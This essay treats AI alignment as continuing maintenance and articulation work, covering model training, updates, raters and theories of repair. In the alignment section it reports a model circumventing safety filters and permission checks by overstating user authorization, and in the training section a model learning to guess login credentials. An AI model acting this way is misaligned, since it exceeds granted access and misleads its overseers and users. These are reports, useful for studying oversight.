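# Maintenance, repair and articulation work as models of continuing AI alignment

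## How a deployed language model is trained, updated and supervised

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The chatbot ChatGPT, which about a billion people use every week, runs on large language models made by OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares an older and a newer model's answers to the same question, whether the user could cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, answered that the rider would probably stay dry, then discussed wind, temperature, coastal mist, clammy cotton shirts and rip currents. The newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered yes, warned of a headwind and suggested a light wind layer.

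Deployed models are updated often. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 on October 7 and 8, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Three weeks later, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans, but did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. In its four-sentence notice, copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI did not mention who made the change or how.

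Researchers who study infrastructure and repair hold that technologies keep working because people keep fixing and adjusting them, and that this work mostly goes unseen. Whether AI systems behave well because of the same kind of work depends on who does what to a model, and when.

### Alignment, behavior and motives

Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior fits what the people it should serve intend or value. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) uses a broader definition, that models should stay in line with human values, ethical principles and social norms. Both definitions leave open whose wishes count when people want different things. For example, a user may enjoy flattery that the company's rules forbid. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) describes users who had grown attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled when it changed. An update can therefore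 bring a model closer to its maker's rules but further from what some users want.

Some researchers use the word "alignment" for a system's motives, meaning the goals it pursues, and not for its behavior. Either can be bad without the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of those models, gives an example. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This unwanted behavior appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. A filter can stop this sort of behavior, but it doesn't change a bad motive if there is one.

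### From raw text to a release candidate

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. A computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Anthropic trains its models on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, among the sources. Engineers build the crawler that collects pages and the software that removes duplicates and unwanted material. Website owners can ask the crawler to stay away. The largest group involved at this stage is the people who wrote the text, nearly all of them for some other purpose. Alignment work already starts during pretraining. OpenAI counts the composition of the pretraining data among the alignment improvements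 in GPT-6 Astra.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff first train the pretrained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. These people are often contractors, some with specialist knowledge of medicine, law or programming.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Much of the scoring is based on the judgments of raters, people whom a company pays to write, compare, score or label outputs. Because raters cannot read millions of responses, engineers train a reward model on their comparisons and use it to score responses. An AI model can also grade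 responses against written principles, an approach that Anthropic developed and calls constitutional AI. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside data-work platforms to choose between responses, judge their safety and attack the model with hostile prompts.

Someone must decide what the signals should reward. OpenAI's researchers weigh, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Policy staff write and revise these documents, and researchers turn them into scores. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's behavior, and a mistake in one signal can affect its behavior elsewhere. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded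 the model for guessing login credentials, and that the habit carried over to exercises outside the training set. Its staff then audited every exercise of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

The result is a candidate for release, which more people test. OpenAI runs it through sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation, and through safety tests that can block a launch. Red teamers inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior. Experienced model designers talk to the candidate at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and rely partly on taste. Finally, a small share of users gets the new model in an A/B test, and analysts compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's. These checks can give conflicting results, as they did before OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within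 days. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 using tens of thousands of machine-generated test conversations, and experts read hundreds of transcripts.

### The parts around the model

The public uses a deployed model, which consists of the trained weights, a system prompt, filters and the software that serves the answers. Changes to the prompt, filters or software can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

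The system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt for its Claude apps supplies current information and encourages certain behavior, such as discussing topics factually, and that the company revises it from time to time. Those revisions do not reach businesses that connect to Claude directly through its programming interface, so the same model can behave differently there than in the apps. Anthropic publishes one version of the current prompt and also uses unpublished ones. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its chat app, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* indicate that in January 2026 the company used the system prompt to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. System prompts are written in ordinary prose,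 and a company can change a model's manner in an afternoon by editing one.

Filters, which engineers call classifiers, check what goes into a model and what comes out. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different filters. Fable is open to everyone, and its filters block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these filters for customers Anthropic has vetted. Trust and safety staff decide how strict a filter should be, knowing that a strict one also blocks harmless requests. When certain filters trigger in Fable, an older Claude model takes over the conversation. In testing, Fable with its filters was slightly less aligned than Mythos without them, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic adds that the older models may be less able to give dangerous help.

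Product engineers maintain the rest of the serving software, which determines which model answers and how long it works on a question. In 2025 OpenAI used a program called a router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. That October, after retraining GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts, the company began sending many of these conversations to that model instead. Engineers can also change a setting by mistake. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time one of its models spent thinking in two modes because users preferred faster replies, and unintentionally reduced it in a third mode, meant for people who wanted the most thorough answers. It restored the third mode's earlier thinking time on February 4.

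### After release

Work on a model continues after its release. Between May 2024 and May 2025 OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small adjustments that staff had first tested separately. Users contribute too, often without thinking of it as work, because a thumbs-down in ChatGPT can become a reward signal in later training. Some updates are tiny. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced the teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe", with which GPT-5.3 Instant ended its answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a change in tone a month earlier "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

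Monitoring sometimes shows that an update has made things worse. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools detected a rise in content flags from a version of its o4-mini model that was less than a week old and was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI rolled back to the earlier version. Old attacks also need monitoring. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) that testers had found in previous rounds.

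Companies also retire models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations with it continued automatically with a successor. A model can also change without a change of name. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under European Union law, applies to that model and to all later releases in its lifecycle.

Businesses fine-tune models made by other companies, meaning that they train them further on their own documents and tasks. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such training weakened a model's safety behavior even though the added data were harmless. An engineer who adapts a chatbot to an insurer's claims forms may therefore be doing or undoing alignment work without intending to.

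### Certification and upkeep

Alignment can be seen either as a property that a company builds into a model during training and certifies before release, or as a condition that people have to keep up for as long as the model is in use. This upkeep includes both maintenance, the recurring work that keeps a system within acceptable bounds, and repair, which restores the system after a breakdown.

Company practice can include both certification and upkeep. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a release judgment based on tests of the final candidate and trends across earlier snapshots. The company also issues Risk Reports on a separate schedule, each covering all its models at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic rated overall alignment risk very low, but by September it had raised the rating to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone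 who thinks in terms of certification will suspect that the July tests were too weak and want better ones, while someone who thinks in terms of upkeep will expect such revisions and ask how quickly the company noticed they were needed.

The pictures also differ over what a test should examine. Anthropic's alignment tests focus on the model itself, under a variety of system prompts, much more than on particular apps. That suits certification, which needs a stable object. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues instead that alignment in use depends partly on workflow, accountability and the repair of misunderstandings, and that neither the weights nor the final responses capture these.

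Then there is time. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how models can go on learning, holds that the target of alignment itself moves as regulations, norms and known failures change. It writes the task as a quantity for training to make small, which in simplified notation is:

$$P_t + \lambda R - \gamma M$$

Here P measures how badly the model meets people's preferences at time t. R penalizes the model for departing from earlier versions that behaved acceptably, and λ weights this penalty. The optional term M draws on a memory of past preferences and is weighted by γ. Training on one fixed set of preferences would not need t.

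A certificate of alignment is more reliable if nobody changes the model afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of outward behavior cannot guarantee alignment after an update, but the proof applies only to models whose weights change. A company could freeze a model, though the world in which people use it would keep changing. Certification also matters because later maintenance cannot undo some harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for dangers this severe before release.

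Treating alignment as maintenance raises the questions of whose labor keeps models aligned and which failures this view leads people to overlook because they assume that someone will be able to fix them.

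## What maintenance and repair mean

Maintenance keeps a working system going, repair restores or remakes one that has broken down, and innovation introduces something people did not have before. A driver who changes a car's oil is maintaining it. A mechanic who replaces a car's seized engine is repairing the car, so whether a job counts as repair or replacement depends on which object one has in mind.

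In practice these activities overlap. *The organization is a repair shop*, a study of a German metalworking company with about 115 employees, describes production lines where machines routinely failed. Shift supervisors got them going again through skill and improvisation, which one manager called "firefighting". The production manager recorded the stoppages and looked for lasting solutions, which is closer to maintenance. In 2013 the company also replaced its planning software because managers feared that the old system could fail at any minute. The study treats this replacement as a repair of the company. The replacement led to more repairs, and staff carried slips of paper between offices to fill gaps left by the new software.

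Who does the work also varies. Discard Studies' *Beyond breakdown* (2017) reports that cars in rich countries are so full of electronics that only well-equipped specialists can service them, while people in many poorer countries keep second-hand cars on the road for years through constant repairs. Most commercial language models also depend on specialists. A user can rephrase a request or report a bad answer, but only the company can change the weights.

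The historians of technology Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel argue in *Hail the maintainers* that people wrongly equate "technology" with "innovation", which is only a small part of what happens with technology. Their essay, which Aeon published in 2016 as *Innovation is overvalued. Maintenance often matters more*, opens by claiming that upkeep affects daily life more than the vast majority of innovations do. Fortune (2016) extended the argument to companies, which depend on skilled people to keep customers happy and systems running. Graham and Thrift (2007), in *Out of Order*, had already asked why social scientists paid so little attention to repair. They blamed the way modern societies imagine infrastructure, using car travel and the electricity supply behind computer networks as examples. They also saw breakdown as a way societies learn, a point that *Maintenance and Care*, in Places Journal,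 takes up.

### Broken world thinking

In *Rethinking Repair*, a chapter in an MIT Press collection on media technologies, Steven Jackson (2014) turned these complaints into a theory. He proposes "broken world thinking", which means starting the study of technology from erosion, breakdown and decay instead of novelty and growth. He recognizes that technical and social systems are fragile and admires the work that holds them together. Jackson uses "repair" for acts that maintain a system as well as acts that transform it, so his claims about repair apply to upkeep in general. He sees repair as closely related to articulation work, the fitting together of tasks, people and rules.

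Jackson argues that an innovation has limited effect in the world until it is "extended, sustained, and completed in repair", contrary to the usual view that repairers come after inventors and matter less. Drawing on the historian Janet Abbate, he describes early Internet engineers who kept working around the limits of existing protocols and produced some of the network's most valued properties almost by accident. Another of his examples is shipbreaking in Bangladesh, where teams with blowtorches take apart an ocean freighter within weeks and turn its parts to other uses. He cites estimates that such ships supply 80 percent of the country's domestic steel industry.

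These cases show that repair can produce new things. They are weaker evidence that innovation always depends on repair, because Jackson could count almost any improvement made in response to a problem as repair, and then no example could refute his claim. A narrower version is easier to defend for language models. OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-4o's personality a year after releasing it, so people who used the model in its first week saw different behavior from people who used it a year later.

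Designers also influence whether anyone will repair a thing. Jackson describes a 2012 Apple laptop with its memory soldered in place and its battery glued to the case. Apple's defenders answered that most customers would rather throw a computer away than fix it. When the company withdrew 39 products from an environmental rating scheme that required easy disassembly, public buyers said they would review their purchases, and Apple rejoined within about two weeks. Manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer replacement. *The Work of Repair* points out that the skilled labor needed to find a fault and make an object usable again is expensive, while discarded goods keep up the demand for new ones.

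### What fixers know

Jackson also asks whether people who repair things know something that designers and users do not. He begins with Martin Heidegger, who observed that people stop noticing a tool while it works and notice it again when it resists them, and with the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey, who held that conscious thought begins where habit fails. This supports the idea that people can learn from breakdowns, but an attentive designer might learn as much from them as a mechanic, so the claim that repairers have special knowledge needs evidence about repairers themselves.

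The best-known evidence comes from the anthropologist Julian Orr. According to Works in Progress, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto hired Orr in 1979 to provide technical support, and by 1984 he was studying the technicians who serviced the company's photocopiers. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports Xerox's official position that technicians only needed to know how to read and use hand tools, because the service documentation would direct everything else. Orr found that the technicians constantly improvised, with great skill. They usually worked alone, in other people's offices, with unreliable information about what was wrong, and they had to satisfy the customer as well as fix the machine.

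Orr's book *Talking about Machines*, first published in 1996, explains how the technicians managed. According to Geiger's (2008) summary, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, novices used the manuals, but other technicians opened them only as a last resort. Technicians diagnosed most faults by touch and sound, which are hard to put into writing, and they learned from one another about shortcuts and errors in the documentation. They also told "war stories" about difficult faults. These stories describe both a fix and the circumstances in which it worked, so a listener can judge whether it applies to the copier in front of them. Xerox discouraged technicians from talking to each other, even though they built up much of their expertise that way.

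Orr studied one trade at one company, which was also his employer. He found that the technicians knew things that the people who wrote the manuals did not, but he did not show that the technicians could have designed a better copier. The designers who carry out OpenAI's "vibe checks" may also have knowledge that is hard to capture in a written test. But a copier technician could watch the paper jam, while someone who gets a strange answer from a language model cannot see which of its billions of weights produced it.

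### Four kinds of software maintenance

Software engineers classify maintenance by the reason for a change. SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, from an earlier edition of a standard guide to the profession, gives four categories. Changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made to their deployed models illustrate three of them. For the fourth, *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) compares "hardening" a model, which means making it more robust, to fitting winter tires on a car.

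| Category | Purpose | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix a fault that someone has discovered | In February 2026 OpenAI restored a thinking-time setting that it had reduced by mistake |
| Adaptive | Keep the software usable as its surroundings change | Anthropic revises Claude's system prompt, which supplies current information |
| Perfective | Improve the software for its users, or improve its code or documentation | OpenAI reduced the teasing phrases at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's answers |
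| Preventive | Correct a hidden fault before it causes a failure | Engineers harden a model against hostile inputs before an attacker succeeds |

The categories are not sharply defined. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* defines preventive maintenance differently, as changes that make a program easier to maintain later. Corrective and perfective work are especially hard to distinguish in language models, because the distinction depends on what counts as a fault. In October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering. The change was corrective if the company's behavior specification already ruled out that degree of flattery, and perfective if the company had simply come to prefer a cooler tone. When a specification is written in ordinary prose, many changes could be described either way.

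*SWEBOK v4*, the current edition of the guide, adds two categories. Emergency maintenance is an unscheduled change that keeps a system running until engineers can correct it properly, and additive maintenance provides new functions. The guide also reports that over 80 percent of software maintenance goes into enhancing and adapting software rather than fixing faults. Much of that work adds new features, which an AI company would often count as capability work, so the figure does not show that most work on software is upkeep in the everyday sense. These maintenance figures are also old. George Mason University's breakdown, which classes half of all maintenance as perfective and 21 percent as corrective, rests on studies from the early 1980s, and its page includes a warning to treat the breakdown with caution.

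### The law of continuing change

In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied the history of OS/360, an IBM operating system with more than twenty releases. They proposed a law of continuing change, under which a system in use keeps changing until people judge it more cost-effective to freeze it and create it again. Software does not wear out, but faults, new hardware, new business opportunities and users who want more all create pressure to change it.

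Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* later restated the law for programs that deal with real-world problems. Such a program becomes progressively less satisfactory unless it is continually adapted. Programmers build assumptions about the world into their software, and more of those assumptions become false over time, partly because installing the software changes the setting it was designed for. If students use a chatbot for homework, for instance, teachers may change the homework, and then the chatbot's way of helping may no longer suit the school. The model's behavior then fits what people want less well, even though its weights have not changed.

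Critics objected to the word "law". Some said that Lehman had described the habits of programmers and managers, perhaps only those at IBM in the 1970s. Others said that his data were not statistically significant. Lehman answered that he had checked the pattern against several other systems and had never claimed to derive the laws from statistics, since even the best case had only about twenty data points. He also admitted that he had chosen the word partly by intuition. It is safest to treat the law as a well-supported generalization about large programs that people write by hand.

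A companion law may apply less well to language models. Belady and Lehman held that each change makes a program more disorderly unless someone works to tidy it up. Three releases of OS/360 each added more than about 400 modules, the units in which Belady and Lehman measured its size. The first of these was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two brought delays and disappointing performance. System prompts, filters and routing software can become disorderly in the same way, but a model's weights need not, because a company can train a new set from the beginning.

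### Is a retrained model repaired or new?

That possibility complicates the definitions, because a company that retrains a model to remove a fault might be repairing the old model or replacing it. Lehman's law does not settle which. In its 1974 wording, reproduced in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), change continues until it is more economical to replace a system with "a new or restructured" one, and a restructured system might still be the same system. Chen and Das list fixes of increasing cost, from a quick patch through a replaced module and a partial upgrade to a complete rebuild, but they do not say at which point the old model ends.

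Engineers who track software versions have more precise terms. *SWEBOK v4* uses "succession" for the relation between an item and its later versions, and "derivation" for the relation between an item and a separate one developed from it. If engineers adjust a model's existing weights, they produce a later version of the same model, and "repair" is a fair name for the work when it removes a fault. If they start again from random weights and reuse only the data, the reward signals and the behavior specification, they have derived a new model from the old one's materials. The product name doesn't reliably show which they did, since a company can change the weights and keep the name, or change the name and keep the weights.

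The answer also depends on which object is meant, as it did with the car and its engine. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT from one model to the next in August 2026, it replaced the model but maintained the service. Most users think of the service as what they use, so for them the change was maintenance.

*Repair's diverse transformative geographies* traces "repair" to a Middle English verb meaning to go back or return, so the word suggests an earlier, intact state. OpenAI's restoration of a thinking-time setting fits this sense well, but training away a bad habit that a model has had since its release does not, because there is no good earlier version to return to. The definition of repair therefore has to include remaking as well as restoring.

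The choice of word matters most for testing. After changing an ordinary program, engineers trace which parts the change affects and rerun selected tests on them. Retraining adjusts weights that contribute to many behaviors, so its effects can turn up far from its target, as they did with Mythos 5.1's guessing of login credentials. A company should therefore test a retrained model as if it were new, even if it can reasonably call the model repaired.

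### Care, and when to stop

Jackson's remaining theme is ethical. He draws on feminist writers such as Carol Gilligan, who ground ethics in particular relationships of dependence and responsibility rather than in impartial rules. Caring for something, whether a sick relative or a technical system, means both looking after it and accepting a moral relation to it. Jackson leaves open whether people can love objects, but the responsibility does not depend on the answer, because neglected systems hurt people. In 2018 a faulty power line probably started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in California, and investigators found that the utility company had failed for years to inspect and maintain its lines properly.

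The fire example comes from *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*, an essay by Pendergrast and Pendergrast for the AI Now Institute. It is an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Its latest references date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and its examples are mostly databases and maps. A database that nobody updates shows the world as it was on one day, and a self-driving car needs both an accurate map and a well-kept road. The Pendergrasts suggest that upkeep could turn vague ethical principles into practice, for example when staff monitor a system for unfair results or keep its documentation good enough for an audit. They also draw on Māori ideas of guardianship, in which data remain connected to the people they describe and someone has a duty to look after the data.

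The Pendergrasts' list of maintainers runs from workers who label data for a few cents a task to officials who decide when to use an AI system. The list draws attention to people whom most accounts of AI leave out, but it is so broad that it hardly separates maintenance from other work on AI. The Pendergrasts grant that AI maintenance overlaps heavily with design, testing and repair. They offer no evidence that better-maintained systems are fairer, so the essay is best read as a proposal.

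The Pendergrasts also ask why anyone should maintain systems that do harm. Jackson had already warned that broken world thinking doesn't automatically favor keeping things as they are, and that repair can serve terrible ends, as it did when people in wartime Germany kept the Nazi war machine running. *Repair matters*, an editorial on the politics of repair, denies that repair is good in itself and asks who does it and for whom. The Pendergrasts answer that maintenance can include shutting a system down. They quote a feminist manifesto whose signatories commit to laying data "to rest" when the data no longer serve the people they came from. Engineers already define maintenance this way. *SWEBOK v4* lists retiring software among the purposes of maintenance, and ISO's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022) covers disposal.

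A definition of maintenance that includes shutdown permits maintainers to end a system but gives them no reason to. The Pendergrasts believe that people who work closely with a system are often best placed to judge it critically. But they may also depend on it. Geiger notes that the copier technicians had jobs because the machines kept breaking. An AI company likewise has a financial reason to patch a profitable product instead of withdrawing it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, a successor replaced it and ChatGPT continued as before. The Pendergrasts do not say who should have the authority to end a service altogether.

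## Articulation work and invisible work

Sorting maintenance by its purpose leaves out the work of coordinating the tasks. Before an engineer can correct a faulty setting in a chatbot, someone has to notice the fault, work out whose job it is, agree on a time for the change and warn the people whose own work depends on it. Sociologists call this articulation work. They use "articulation" in its mechanical sense, as in an articulated truck, whose parts are joined so that they can move together.

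### Strauss on projects

The American sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea of articulation work with colleagues while studying hospitals. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) distinguishes articulation work from the articulation process. Articulation work consists of the specific acts of ordering tasks, grouping them and lining up larger units such as subprojects. The articulation process is everything an organization does to bring the parts of its work together and keep them together. It includes finding money and equipment, dividing up the labor, matching people to tasks and supervising them. It also includes negotiating, persuading, teaching, manipulating and coercing, and Strauss thinks the rest would not go on for long without these.

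His account of recovery from surgery shows the difference. To avoid lung infections after certain operations, patients have to cough and breathe deeply, which can be very painful. A nurse therefore explains the exercises before the operation, because the patient may be too drowsy to take them in afterwards, and schedules them for a time when the pain is not at its worst. That scheduling is articulation work, while the hospital's arrangements for staffing the ward, prescribing painkillers and calling in a respiratory therapist belong to the wider process. If another patient delays the nurse, the painkiller and the therapist's visit no longer coincide, and someone has to rearrange them.

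Strauss also distinguishes explicit from implicit articulation work. The work is explicit when coordination is someone's assigned job. Secretaries on research projects do a great deal of it implicitly, and colleagues who call them invaluable seldom credit them for it. At an AI company, a release manager would do explicit articulation work. A researcher who happens to know that two teams are changing the same behavior, and puts them in touch, would do it implicitly.

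When work is routine, even the people doing it may not notice how it is coordinated. In Strauss's example, a standard hip replacement, coordination can seem automatic to the staff, and they may be unable to say how it happens. A small disruption makes the coordination visible for a while. If complications pile up, the doctors call in one specialist after another, treatments cause side effects that need their own treatment, and people lose their tempers. Strauss and his colleagues call the result a "cumulative mess".

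One of his examples comes from an early artificial intelligence research program. A researcher would take a problem away, work on it alone and then have to "restore" it to the main project. This could be difficult because the program left much to individual discretion and unspoken understanding. OpenAI faced a similar task when it combined separately tested adjustments into each major update of GPT-4o.

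Strauss limits his scheme to projects, which have a goal and an end, and says that other kinds of work probably need other models. An update to a language model is a project in this sense. The service the model belongs to has no planned end, so his account fits a single update better than years of upkeep.

### Why instructions run out

Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star gave the term a narrower meaning in *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986), which uses an insurance case. For them, articulation work is what people do when the unexpected happens. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a passage from Geoffrey Bowker and Star's book *Sorting Things Out*, describes it as work done in real time to get things back on track and adjust people's actions to unforeseen circumstances. In the book's example, the host of a talk has forgotten to order a projector, so someone has to print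 and assemble a handout in a hurry.

Gerson and Star argue that articulation work never disappears because nobody can fully specify a job's requirements before encountering local conditions. A company can add a rule for each surprise, but conditions will arise that the new rule doesn't cover. This argument shows that some articulation work will always remain, but not how much. A good rule can still settle a problem that used to take someone an afternoon.

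How much articulation work remains probably depends on the kind of work. Strauss contrasts hospitals with factories. A factory makes a limited range of uniform products toward clear goals, so its workers have few decisions to make. A hospital is more like a car repair shop, where the damage varies and the outcome is hard to predict. Patients also take part in their own treatment and can disrupt it. A chatbot's users resemble the patients. They bring requests that the company did not choose, and what they type next depends on the answer they got. People who train and support chatbots should therefore expect a lot of articulation work.

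### Visible to whom?

Much of this work goes unnoticed, but Star and Strauss (1999) write in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." People recognize work by indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the setting determines which indicators count. In one of their examples, nuns in a convent pray for sick and troubled people in the community. An elderly nun who can no longer leave her bed might look idle to an outsider, but the convent has a waiting list for prayers, and her praying shortens it.

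People also argue over what counts as work. A British campaign called Wages for Housework insisted that cleaning and raising children had economic value and were not simply acts of love. In May 1996, Canada's census included questions about unpaid work for the first time.

The full article, also included in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), a German collection of Star's papers, describes three ways in which work or workers become invisible. In the first, an employer sees the work but treats the worker as a non-person. When the sociologist Judith Rollins worked as a maid, one family held private conversations in front of her as though the room were empty. Yet employers of maids often supervised the cleaning in minute detail. One maid discovered that her employers were secretly recording her in her own room.

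Work can also go unnoticed even when people can see the worker. Everyone in a hospital sees the nurses, but hospitals routinely threw away nursing records after patients went home, leaving little evidence of what the nurses had done.

Finally, managers can reduce work to abstract indicators. Someone who has never visited a workplace then sets its budget from numbers, without seeing the workers or what they do. Star and Strauss cite a study of cleaners in Finnish companies, where the usual measures were visible dirt and how often a cleaner performed each task. These measures worked badly in buildings where people worried about bacteria and allergies.

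Mistakes of this kind can lead organizations to cut valuable work. In *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the journal issue in which the article appeared, Nardi (1998) suggests that Apple closed its highly regarded company library during budget cuts partly because nobody could see what the librarians did. In September 1997 the staff showed a senior executive around in a last attempt to save the library, and he asked whether the engineers shouldn't already know all this.

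Some people hide their work on purpose. A concert audience does not hear the hours of practice, and scientists leave most of their failed attempts out of the results they publish.

### Infrastructure and breakdown

People who use a system often don't see the work behind it. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, explain this by defining infrastructure as a relation between a system and what people do with it. A city's water supply is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, but for a plumber it is the thing that needs work. They therefore ask when something is infrastructure, and for whom, instead of what infrastructure is.

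Star and Ruhleder's "Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" lists eight properties of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures. People can use it without reassembling it for each task, and it extends beyond a single place or occasion. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a group. It shapes the group's habits, and those habits shape it. It connects to other tools through standards, and it builds on what was there before, as when companies lay optical fiber along old railroad lines. Lastly, people notice it when it breaks.

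Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, software for about 1,400 biologists around the world who studied a tiny worm. They interviewed and observed more than 100 of them in 25 laboratories. Although most of them praised the system, most had not signed on to it. Many turned to Gopher and Mosaic, early tools for using the Internet, because the Internet was growing quickly and the new system was hard to fit into what their laboratories already had. A system can therefore please its intended users and still not become infrastructure.

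ChatGPT is infrastructure for an office worker who drafts letters with it every day, but an object of repair for the engineers who keep it running. Infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, so the office worker notices at once if ChatGPT goes offline. This rule is much less reliable for alignment failures, because a chatbot that flatters users or gives them plausible wrong answers still seems to them to be working. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model is behaving well, and somebody has to look for the failures that users do not see.

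### One rating, step by step

An invented case shows how articulation work can disappear from a model's training. Suppose a company pays a rater to read a prompt and two answers, then mark which answer is better and by how much. The prompt comes from someone whose 80-year-old father takes a blood thinner and has a headache. They ask for just the name of a painkiller he can take. Answer A just says acetaminophen. Answer B also names acetaminophen, but warns that aspirin and ibuprofen increase the risk of bleeding and that a headache after a fall needs emergency care.

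Under one of the company's guidelines, raters should prefer answers that follow the user's instructions about length, and under another they should prefer medical answers that mention serious risks. The rater finds no rule about which guideline takes priority, and the closest worked example is about a recipe. The rater then asks in a chat channel, where a more experienced colleague replies that warnings usually matter more if someone could get hurt. After six minutes, the rater picks B but marks it only "slightly better", because the user did ask for just a name.

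The company's database now holds the prompt, both answers, the choice, its strength, the rater's identity and the time taken, but not the conflict between the guidelines, the search for a rule, the colleague's advice or the reason the rater chose "slightly". The only trace of the articulation work is the six minutes recorded, which look like slowness to a manager who sees just the numbers.

The choice then goes into training a reward model. In a common method, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and engineers treat the chance that a rater prefers B to A as:

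$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half. If B scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the database more probable, which here means raising B's score relative to A's. The formula does not include the rater's reason. The reward model may learn that warnings matter when someone could get hurt, but the choice is equally consistent with preferring longer answers or ignoring requests to be brief. Thousands of other comparisons can help separate these explanations, as long as raters settle similar conflicts in similar ways.

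Another rater who puts the length guideline first will choose A. An analyst who looks only at the choices cannot tell whether one of the raters was careless or the guidelines have a gap. Bowker and Star describe a related difficulty with two clerks who enter data into the same database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out of the medical records, while the other regards it as a routine medical procedure and includes it. Both clerks can follow their instructions and still produce records that do not match. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* calls managing such differences in meaning "categorical work".

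If a supervisor reads the exchange in the chat channel and asks for a rule about priority, the colleague's advice becomes part of the guidelines and later raters can apply it. Otherwise, the next rater who gets such a prompt will have to work out the answer again. The company could also ask raters to write down their reasons. That would preserve more of what happened, but a reward model trained only on the raters' choices would still not use the written reasons.

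### Patchwork and fairness

*Patchwork* (2023), by Sarah Fox, Samantha Shorey and colleagues, uses these ideas to study the arrival of AI in waste work. "Patchwork" is their term for the human labor that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it actually does. If a cleaning robot stopped in front of a misplaced trash can, a janitor who moved the can and restarted the robot would be doing patchwork, but a report might credit the robot with cleaning the whole floor.

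The rater in the invented case works on a model before the public uses it. Patchwork happens afterwards, and the people who do it may have no connection with the company that made the system. Upkeep therefore has to include the work of more people. Not all patchwork is alignment work, however. If a robot cannot get past a trash can, it lacks an ability, and giving it that ability would be capability work.

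Miriam Fahimi and colleagues, in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), interviewed computer scientists who try to make AI systems fairer. Critics say this field relies too heavily on technical methods and should draw more on the social sciences. The interviewees did so to some extent, but conditions in their organizations and the amount of articulation work involved limited what they could do. The study builds on the sociologist Joan Fujimura's idea that a research problem is "doable" only when the experiment, the laboratory and the world outside it fit together. For example, a computer scientist may want to consult the people a system affects but lack the money, the time or a journal that would publish the work.

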